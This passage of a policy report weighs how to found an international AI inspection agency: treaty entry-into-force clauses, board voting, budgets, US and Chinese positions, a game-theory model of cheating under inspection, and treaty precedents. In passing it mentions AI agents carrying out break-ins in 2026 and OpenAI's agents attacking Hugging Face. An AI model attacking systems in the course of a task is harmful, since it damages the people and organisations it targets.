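A club can start with a few governments and become a formal organisation later. Countries outside it cannot block it. Chesterman and Hall's coalition and Belfield's agency would both begin this way, although Belfield warns that building his four institutions may take years or decades. The Financial Action Task Force issued its first recommendations within a year of its founding in 1989. Becoming formal takes much longer. The states that signed the 1975 Helsinki agreement on European security did not turn their conferences into an organisation, the OSCE, until 1995, and it still has no founding treaty. Club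 members can make promises to one another, but they have to pass national laws to bind a company.

Only a new treaty can give international inspectors a legal right to enter sites in many countries. Whether the organisation sits inside or outside the UN system makes little difference to its powers, because they come from the treaty, which binds only the states that join. A link to the UN can let it report directly to the Security Council, while staying outside lets the founders decide how fast to move and which states to invite. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) outside the UN, partly to avoid waiting for a consensus there, and China did the same with WAICO. A state that dislikes a treaty can stay out, but it can stop the others only if they negotiate by consensus or require its ratification for the treaty to take effect.

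### How long the precedents took

| Body | First proposal or formal talks | Treaty text agreed | In force | First meeting of all members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | September 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | May 1947 | Under 3 years |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | October 1957 | Under 4 years |
| IMO | 1946 | March 1948 | March 1958 | January 1959 | About 12 years |
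| OPCW | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | May 1997 | About 17 years |
| IRENA | 1990 | January 2009 | July 2010 | April 2011 | About 21 years |

The totals differ so much mainly because governments can ignore a proposal for years. The German politician Hermann Scheer and his allies proposed a renewable energy agency in 1990, but the first preparatory conference did not meet until April 2008. The remaining work took three years. The IMO's delay came at ratification. Its treaty was ready in two years, but several shipping countries took a decade to ratify it because they feared it would interfere with their companies' business.

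If states opened negotiations on an AI agency in May 2027, when the Global Dialogue meets in New York, and moved as fast as the IAEA's founders, it would hold its first conference in about March 2031. At ICAO's pace, the conference would be in January 2030. Both dates are optimistic, because the United States wanted ICAO and the IAEA to exist.

Some work can start before the treaty is in force. ICAO's founders ran a provisional organisation from June 1945, and the IAEA's Statute created a preparatory commission, funded by a UN loan, on the day it opened for signature. The test ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) has gone furthest. Its secretariat started work in March 1997, less than six months after the treaty opened for signature, and has been preparing for nearly thirty years. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 325 staff, a 2026 budget of $139.3 million and 293 certified monitoring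 stations out of a planned 321. However, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

A preparatory commission for AI could likewise hire testers, agree on methods and rehearse visits to companies, but it would need the company's consent for each visit.

### Entry-into-force clauses

If a treaty's entry-into-force clause names a group of states and requires some of them to ratify, the smallest number that can block the treaty is:

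*blocking group = states named − number required + 1*

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Smallest blocking group | Time from opening to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 18, including 3 of 5 named powers | 3 of the named powers | 9 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 22, including 17 states with a working reactor | About 14 of the roughly 30 states with reactors | 25 months |
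| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | No small group | 51 months |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 44 named states | 1 | Not in force after 30 years |

The five powers in the IAEA's clause were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. By 19 July 1957, twenty states had ratified the Statute, including only one of the five, the Soviet Union. The other four deposited their ratifications together on 29 July, and the Statute took effect that day. Under the clause, any three of the five could have blocked the agency, but no single power could. The Soviet Union and its allies also could not start the agency without the West.

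The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect without ratification by any particular state. Hungary's ratification in October 1996, the 65th, started a 180-day countdown, after which the treaty would take effect with or without the United States. The US Senate approved it five days before the countdown ended.

Negotiators of the test ban treaty chose the strictest rule, which requires all 44 states on a list to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Those states had research or power reactors at the time, as Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains. Having a reactor made sense as a measure of who might build a bomb, but the rule gave each of the 44 a veto. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, with nine of the required states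 missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is further from taking effect than it was four years ago.

#### Two clauses for an AI treaty

The first draft follows the IAEA's pattern and names states that either train frontier models or control part of the chip supply:

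> This Agreement enters into force ninety days after twenty states have ratified it, including at least four of the following: China, Japan, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Any three of these six could block the treaty, for example the United States, Japan and South Korea. China would have more trouble than the United States finding two partners on the list. The United States and China could not block the treaty alone, because the other four would be enough to bring it into force. Without them, the treaty would cover the makers of chipmaking machines and much of the world's fast memory, but not the countries where companies train most frontier models. Taiwan makes most of the chips but cannot be on the list, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

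Some founders would rather name only the United States and China and give each a veto, because they see no point in limits that apply to only one of the two.

The second draft uses computing power, much as the IMO's founding treaty required seven of its first 21 members to have large merchant fleets:

> This Agreement enters into force ninety days after twenty-five states have ratified it, if those states together host at least 20% of the computing power listed in Annex 1.

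The UN Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the power of the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. If the annex used these figures, the percentage set in the clause would determine which countries could block the treaty even if every other country ratified it.

| Computing power required | Can the US block alone? | Can China block alone? | Can they block together? |
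|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | No | No |
| 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a 20% threshold, the treaty could start with the United States and any 24 other states. It could also start with China and 24 others, but only if those 24 supplied at least 5% of the world's computing power, half of what exists outside the two countries. A few large European and Asian states could therefore block the treaty by staying out along with the United States.

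The annex should fix the figures on a set date. Otherwise a government could dispute the estimates or build enough data centres to gain a veto while others were ratifying. The drafters would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts for the United States or for the host country.

Either clause could let part of the agency start sooner. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America set demanding conditions for taking effect but let each state waive them and apply the treaty at once. An AI treaty could start incident reporting after ten ratifications and delay limits on training until both the United States and China had joined.

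### Votes and seats

When a body's full membership votes, each state usually has one vote. The UN assesses the United States at 22,000 times the rate for Kiribati, yet each has one vote in the General Assembly. This rule appeals to small states, but a large contributor that keeps losing votes may stop paying.

Consensus protects large and small states alike, since any of them can refuse, but it can also let one country hold up everyone else. In August 1996, India blocked the test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where a large majority adopted it. But the treaty could not take effect until 44 specified states, including India, had ratified it, so India could still block it.

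The IAEA's founders tried to balance equality and power by giving the full membership a yearly conference and leaving most decisions to a smaller Board. The original Statute reserved seats for the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and for the most advanced member in each region those five did not cover. Three more seats went to other uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance, and the conference elected ten members. The Board had 23 seats under these rules and has 35 today. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds.

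The IAEA's outgoing Board decides which members are most advanced, but a new agency has no outgoing Board, so the IAEA's preparatory commission made the first choice. The Statute named 12 of the commission's 18 members. Governments that want influence over an AI agency should therefore give its preparatory commission as much attention as its permanent rules.

An AI agency's Board might have 25 seats: five for the states most advanced in training models or making chips, five for regional leaders and fifteen for elected members. With a simple majority, 13 members could order an inspection even if all five advanced states objected. If the treaty required two thirds, an inspection would need 17 votes, and the advanced states could block it with only four allies. The advanced states would probably demand the higher threshold. A reasonable compromise is to require two thirds for the budget and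 new limits, and a simple majority for inspections and findings of breach. No member should vote on its own case.

#### Companies and civil society

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has gone furthest in giving votes to people outside government. Since 1919 each member state has sent two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its conference, and they vote independently. Each government must choose the last two in agreement with its country's main employers' and workers' organisations.

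The ILO's system would be hard to copy for AI. Employer delegates at the ILO represent millions of businesses, whereas Belfield expects frontier AI governance to concentrate on five to ten very large companies, so industry delegates would often vote on inspections of their own companies. People harmed by AI systems, unlike workers with unions, mostly have no organisation of their own that could choose a delegate.

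It would be safer to give companies and civil society groups seats on the committees that write technical standards, and keep them off the Board. Civil society groups should also be able to send evidence directly to the inspectors, because an engineer who has seen a hidden training run may not trust the government to pass on the evidence. The IAEA's Statute has two rules worth copying to protect companies. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency or disclose industrial secrets.

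### What the agency would cost

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. The table divides up that sum using the UN's own scale. The rates come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* and the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*, which also gives the regular-budget rates for the permanent members of the Security Council.

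| Country | Share | Contribution | Contribution if the US stays out and the others fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | €97.3 million | – |
| China | 20.004% | €88.4 million | €113.4 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | €30.6 million | €39.3 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | €25.2 million | €32.3 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | €17.6 million | €22.6 million |
| France | 3.858% | €17.1 million | €21.9 million |
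| Italy | 2.813% | €12.4 million | €15.9 million |
| Russia | 2.094% | €9.3 million | €11.9 million |
| India | 1.106% | €4.9 million | €6.3 million |
| All others | 31.512% | €139.3 million | €178.6 million |

If the United States stayed out and nobody filled the gap, the agency would have €344.8 million. If China stayed out too, it would have €256.4 million. If only the United States stayed out and the other members covered its share, each would pay 28% more, and China would provide over a quarter of the budget. Western governments might not prefer that to a smaller agency.

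The IAEA depends on its largest payer even more than the table suggests. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the highest base rate at 25%, compared with 22% at the UN.

#### Testers and computing power

That budget pays for nuclear inspectors. An AI agency would need people who can test frontier models, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers more than $500,000 a year, including shares. If the agency hired 150 testers at a total cost of €400,000 each, still below many companies' offers, the team would cost €60 million a year. At €200,000 each, closer to the cost of an ordinary UN specialist, the team would cost €30 million, but the agency would struggle to recruit the people it needs most.

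The testers would also need computing power. If they rented 2,000 advanced chips all year at an assumed €2.50 an hour, the bill would be:

*2,000 chips × 8,760 hours × €2.50 = €43.8 million*

With the better-paid team, testing would cost €103.8 million a year, slightly more than the American contribution in the table. An agency with the OPCW's budget of €83 million could not afford it. The numbers of testers and chips are guesses, but testing would still be a major expense if they were doubled or halved.

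The agency could save money by having developers supply the computing power for tests run on their premises, though it would still need some chips of its own to prepare the tests. It could also borrow staff from national AI institutes, just as the test ban organisation receives experts paid for by their governments. Because borrowed testers may feel loyal to the government that pays them, they should not test models from their own country.

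#### Making the money more reliable

A lower ceiling on contributions would limit the damage if a large payer left. If the United States and China each paid 10%, the other members would pay about 38% more than under the UN scale, but the agency would lose only a tenth of its budget if either country left. The two countries would also have a weaker claim to special treatment.

ITU members choose how much to pay, in units of 318,000 Swiss francs a year. They have pledged about 356 units for 2026, or 113 million francs, which covers roughly 70% of the budget. Letting members choose might attract a country that rejects a fixed share, but it leaves the agency dependent on each government's goodwill.

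Voluntary gifts have a similar weakness. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an article for a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, warns that donors can gain disproportionate influence over the IAEA's priorities. Fees from developers would be steadier. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from the companies whose products it assesses. But an AI agency could collect fees only if its members legally required companies to pay. It would also need to set the fees by a fixed formula so that no company could bargain over its bill.

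The agency should also be able to keep unspent money as a reserve. In June 2026, the UN's members dropped their rule requiring the UN to return such money, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

### Early signs of failure

**Signatures without ratifications** are the earliest warning sign. Seventy countries signed the IAEA's Statute on its first day, according to Hansard (1957), the record of the British parliament. Nine months later 26 had ratified it, including all five named powers. The test ban treaty has been ratified by 179 of its 187 signatories, a much higher share, but the states that have not ratified it include most of those that could resume testing. For AI, the number to watch is the share of the world's computing power in countries that have ratified.

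**Arrears** can do more harm than a refusal to join, because the agency has already budgeted for the money. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch (2026), *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The IAEA was also owed €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total (European Union, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*). By June 2026 the IAEA had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues (European Union, *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026)).

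A government may not pay for an agency even when it considers the agency useful. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the US State Department had itself said that the two agencies directly advance American security. The penalties don't help much either, because an IAEA member loses its vote only when it owes as much as its last two years' dues. A government could therefore always pay a year late and keep its vote. For the United States, the threshold would be €194.5 million, based on the contribution in the table. An AI treaty could instead suspend the vote after one year and bar members in arrears from the Board.

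**Vacant posts** show whether the agency can do its job. The test ban organisation looks healthy on this measure, with fewer than 5% of its posts vacant and two thirds of its staff working on verification. An AI agency would need to publish a separate figure for its testers, because an average of 5% could hide a testing team with half its posts vacant. Late reports are a related sign. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working for the IPCC warned in an open letter about a lack of funds and the timetable for their next reports.

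**A Board that never finds a breach** is the hardest sign to interpret. It may mean that everyone is complying, or that inspections are missing breaches. The IAEA's Board made its first finding of a breach in 1991, 34 years after the agency opened, against Iraq, whose secret programme the regular inspections had missed. A count of refused or delayed visits would help to distinguish the two cases. For example, the IAEA cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is, but it has reported that it cannot get in to check.

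The agency could also test its own inspectors. The test ban organisation rehearses its inspections in large field exercises, and chose Namibia to host one in 2026, the first since 2014. A member of the AI agency could run a harmless training job above the limit and tell only the agency's head and an outside auditor. If the inspectors missed it, the Board would know that their failure to find violations was weak evidence that members were complying.

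## Winning the consent of powerful states and companies

An entry-into-force clause can prevent the United States or China from blocking an AI agency, but neither country has to join. An agency that neither joined would have little to inspect, because together they have about 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. Both governments stated their positions at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026.

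### What governments want

#### The United States

According to the Center on International Cooperation, France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach, which would make the technology a matter for the Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against letting such discussions drift towards "global governance". He had taken the same line in a speech to the Council a year earlier. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, summarises that speech as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 evidently did not change the American position.

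President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that in the same week Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The administration objects to any organisation with authority over the United States but seems much less opposed to practical deals with one government at a time.

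At home, the Trump administration relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

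The accord gives other countries no rights, but a company could show its audit report to a foreign regulator without the United States joining anything. An agency could make this easier by publishing a common format for audits.

#### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater say, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He wanted a widely accepted global framework soon. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides, presumably with American export controls in mind.

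According to Xinhua's report of the speech, Fu supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but did not ask for inspections. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN, a cautious wording that seems about right. Supporting the UN commits China to little while the UN's AI bodies can only study and discuss civilian AI. China accepts chemical weapons inspectors and aviation auditors, which suggests that it has no objection in principle to outside checks, but it has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty after thirty years.

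Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although the two governments planned a channel for incidents.

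According to Roytburg, looser controls on chip exports were among Xi's main requests, so the United States could offer them in exchange for inspections. American officials would object that the chips could also strengthen China's armed forces. The bargain would also be hard to undo once China had the chips.

#### The European Union, Britain and India

The EU can already demand access to general-purpose models offered in its market, so it needs an agency mainly for models that developers keep in-house or sell elsewhere. It would probably resist an agency with weaker standards than its own, because American companies could cite those standards as a reason to relax the AI Act. Several EU members also see AI as a security question. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on the subject that Slovenia issued in December 2025 with the support of France,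 Denmark and Greece.

Britain has become more ambitious since September 2025, when its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to a United Nations summary. That word implies coping with powerful AI more than limiting it. Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact goes further. Its well-funded testing institute could also supply much of an agency's early expertise.

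India's priority is access to AI. Its government subsidises a pool of more than 38,000 AI chips, which Indian researchers and start-ups can rent for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of its exception for five nuclear powers, and would probably raise the same objection to a limit on AI training that preserved the American and Chinese lead.

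#### States without frontier AI

Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation, told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many governments without frontier AI share this worry. They often demand computing power first, because a country with trained engineers but no chips has to rent it from foreign companies.

An agency could afford to offer countries some computing power. At €2.50 per chip per hour, giving researchers in each of 100 countries the use of 100 advanced chips would cost €219 million a year, about half the IAEA's regular budget. A hundred chips would let a university adapt existing models to local languages and test them, but not train a frontier model. In return, governments could accept reporting duties and keep unregistered chips out of their territory. The offer would not persuade the United States or China, but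 it could win votes for the agency and make smuggling harder.

### What companies want

AI companies disagree about whether anyone should coordinate the pace of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a three-step safety plan that included a slowdown that companies and countries would coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Amodei does not want a complete halt. He estimated that companies use only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value, so customers could keep benefiting from existing models while development slowed.

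At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would also need common tests, an alert system for serious incidents and ways to verify one another's commitments. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for fast incident reports. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises both speeches. Altman also said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio went further than either and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

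Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks each company should set its own pace. He argues that customers won't use agents that disobey them, and that companies face heavy liability for harm. Meta delayed its own agent, Muse, without asking competitors to do the same. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

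Market pressure should work for faults that customers notice, but it works less well when the harm falls on someone else. In the Medicare breach, for example, the victim was not OpenAI's customer. Liability is also limited, because victims have to know about the harm before they can sue.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worries more about a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue wants developers to publish full records of what their agents do. The records would help outside investigators, though they could also reveal customers' data and methods of attack.

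Each of these positions fits a business interest. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and can afford extensive testing, which smaller competitors might not be able to do. Nvidia sells chips to almost all the competing AI developers, and Hugging Face hosts open models. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a slowdown, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

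Meta and Nvidia reject a coordinated slowdown but have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord. An agency that began with audits and incident reports would therefore face less resistance from companies than one that tried to set the pace of research.

### The incentive to cheat

A simple game shows why governments may race even when they would all prefer not to. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, which means keeping frontier training within agreed limits. The numbers show how much each government values the result, with the American figure first.

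| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if China shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had shown restraint.

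Inspections can change this. Let *p* be the chance that one side detects the other's cheating, and suppose that a detected cheat leads both sides to race. A government that cheats while the other restrains can expect:

*p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p*

This is less than 3, the value of mutual restraint, when *p* is more than one third. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, and several weak methods can be enough. Three independent methods that each have a 15% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 39% chance.

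Detection alone does not start cooperation, though. If a government is sure that its rival will cheat, racing gives it a payoff of 1, while restraint gives it 1 if it detects the cheating and 0 otherwise. Governments still need some trust, but they need less as detection improves. With a 50% chance of detection, restraint is the better choice if a government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to show restraint. With an 80% chance of detection, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

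#### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. If racing alone were worth 10 because the winner expected lasting military dominance, inspectors would need a 78% chance of detecting cheating. If a race between both countries could end in catastrophe and was worth −5 to each, an 11% chance would be enough. A government that thought it might lose control of its own model might value racing alone at less than 3, and would then have no reason to cheat. Much of the disagreement about an agency is about the size of these payoffs, which is one reason shared scientific assessments matter.

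The game also assumes that detection is immediate. If a side that cheats stays ahead for half the period before the other side finds out and catches up, detected cheating is worth 2.5 instead of 1, and the necessary chance of detection rises to two thirds. A false alarm could also start a race when nobody had cheated.

Real governments also do not act as one person. A company may hide a training run from its own government, and a third country might catch up while the two leading countries hold back.

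### Does rivalry rule out an agency?

Earlier treaties give some support to sceptics who argue that the United States and China compete too fiercely to accept a common inspectorate. But rivalry explains less of the treaty record than one might expect.

#### The partial test ban of 1963

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the main obstacle, because scientists at a distance could not always tell them from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

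The negotiators then left underground tests out. In July 1963 they agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments. The treaty took effect that October, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two powers close to nuclear war.

Bitter rivals can therefore agree on limits. But they left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors, and created no agency. They went on testing underground for decades, and France and China refused to join. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on something foreign governments can observe for themselves, such as very large data centres, rather than on what a model can do, which they cannot see from outside.

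#### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after joining. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put government and company secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

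The Cold War had been over for a decade by then, so superpower rivalry is not a good explanation. The technical problem was hard because the same laboratory equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and it fits in a small building. Frontier AI is also dual-use, and it may come to need only small facilities as training becomes more efficient.

The American objection to verification can also change. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban with an AI verification system.

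#### Why chemical companies helped

American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, while drug and biotechnology companies were much more wary of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join the chemical convention. Drug companies had less to gain from the protocol, and a single sample taken by inspectors could reveal a valuable microbe.

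Anyone who gets a copy of a frontier model has most of its value, which makes the model more like a microbe than a chemical plant. AI companies would therefore probably insist on blinded tests before supporting inspections.

#### Treaties without the great powers

In December 1997, 122 states signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has almost stopped. The United States also largely stopped using them for many years. But the ban has weakened. The United States supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty because they feared Russia.

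The International Criminal Court is a closer precedent because it is an organisation with powers over individuals. In July 1998, 120 states adopted its treaty over the objections of seven, including the United States and China, and the court opened in 2002. It can prosecute citizens of countries outside the treaty for crimes on a member's territory, and in 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin of Russia. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited the next year. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutors and judges.

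A coalition can create a working institution against the wishes of the great powers, but the institution has little power over them. An AI coalition would also be asking for more than the landmine ban did, because most armies could manage without landmines, while governments and companies expect enormous gains from frontier AI. If the agency rented its computing power from American cloud companies, sanctions could stop its testing within days.

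### Four strategies

#### A core agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between these two governments would cover most frontier training, and no other approach could limit it effectively. The partial test ban shows that a small group of states can reach agreement quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967.

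So far the two governments have discussed incidents but have not negotiated limits. Other countries might also see a deal between the two as a way to keep the rest behind. France and China objected to the 1963 treaty partly for this reason. To grow into an agency, a two-country deal on AI would have to offer other countries something in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

#### A coalition of the willing

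The coalition of middle powers that Chesterman and Hall propose could start work on testing and incident reports without waiting for the United States or China. It would have some leverage if it included the EU, Japan and South Korea, because the EU is a large market and all three supply equipment to chipmakers. It would also risk American retaliation of the kind threatened over charges on shipping emissions.

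Great powers sometimes join an international agency long after it is founded. The Soviet Union joined the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1970, 23 years after it opened, and China joined the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after it opened. Both cases give some hope that powers that stay out of an AI agency at first would eventually join, but frontier AI will look very different long before 27 years have passed.

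#### The UN first

The UN has the widest membership, and its vote of 117 to 2 for the members of the scientific panel shows that the United States can be nearly alone in opposition. But turning that support into obligations is difficult. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible" at the July 2026 AI for Good summit. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, considered binding global rules essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

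ITU officials see technical standards as the practical place to start. The ITU adopted one for benchmarking AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading efforts to turn it into a testing system. Whoever writes the benchmarks influences what counts as safe, and Stokel-Walker finds China much better organised in standards committees than Western companies. A common test could be useful even to an agency unconnected to the ITU, but the standard is voluntary, like most of the ITU's.

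#### Waiting for a crisis

A disaster can make governments move faster, as Chernobyl did in 1986, but the COVID-19 pandemic shows that even a disaster may not lead to a quick or strong agreement. The virus had killed millions of people by the time governments started negotiating a pandemic treaty, and they did not adopt one until May 2025. The United States took no part in the final stages of the negotiations, and the treaty gives the World Health Organization no authority to order countries to do anything.

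The AI incidents of summer 2026 led to a Security Council meeting, several declarations and an incident channel within about three months, but not to an inspectorate. A worse incident might lead to one, but some AI disasters could be impossible to reverse. Waiting makes sense only for governments that use the time to draft a text and train inspectors.

Governments can combine these strategies. A coalition looks like the best founder for an agency that tests models and forwards incident reports, and the UN is the natural place to offer computing power in return for wider membership. Limits on training would have to wait for an agreement between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because a coalition could not enforce the limits on them.

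### Public support

Most people surveyed favour international rules for AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 76% expected international laws and regulation. Americans have also become uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties' supporters, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

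These surveys do not measure support for an agency with inspectors. A person can want international rules and still object to foreign officials entering a national laboratory, or to rules that slow economic growth. Many respondents have probably never had to weigh the rules against these drawbacks. Views also differ by region, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and those in Europe and North America more nervous, according to *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos. An agency that emphasised danger might therefore appeal least in the regions where it most needed new members.

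Public support has not been enough to bring the United States into some earlier treaties. In a 2010 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 82% of Americans favoured joining the comprehensive nuclear test ban and 70% favoured joining the International Criminal Court. The United States has joined neither. Under its constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In 1997 it had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, after the companies facing inspection had lobbied for it.
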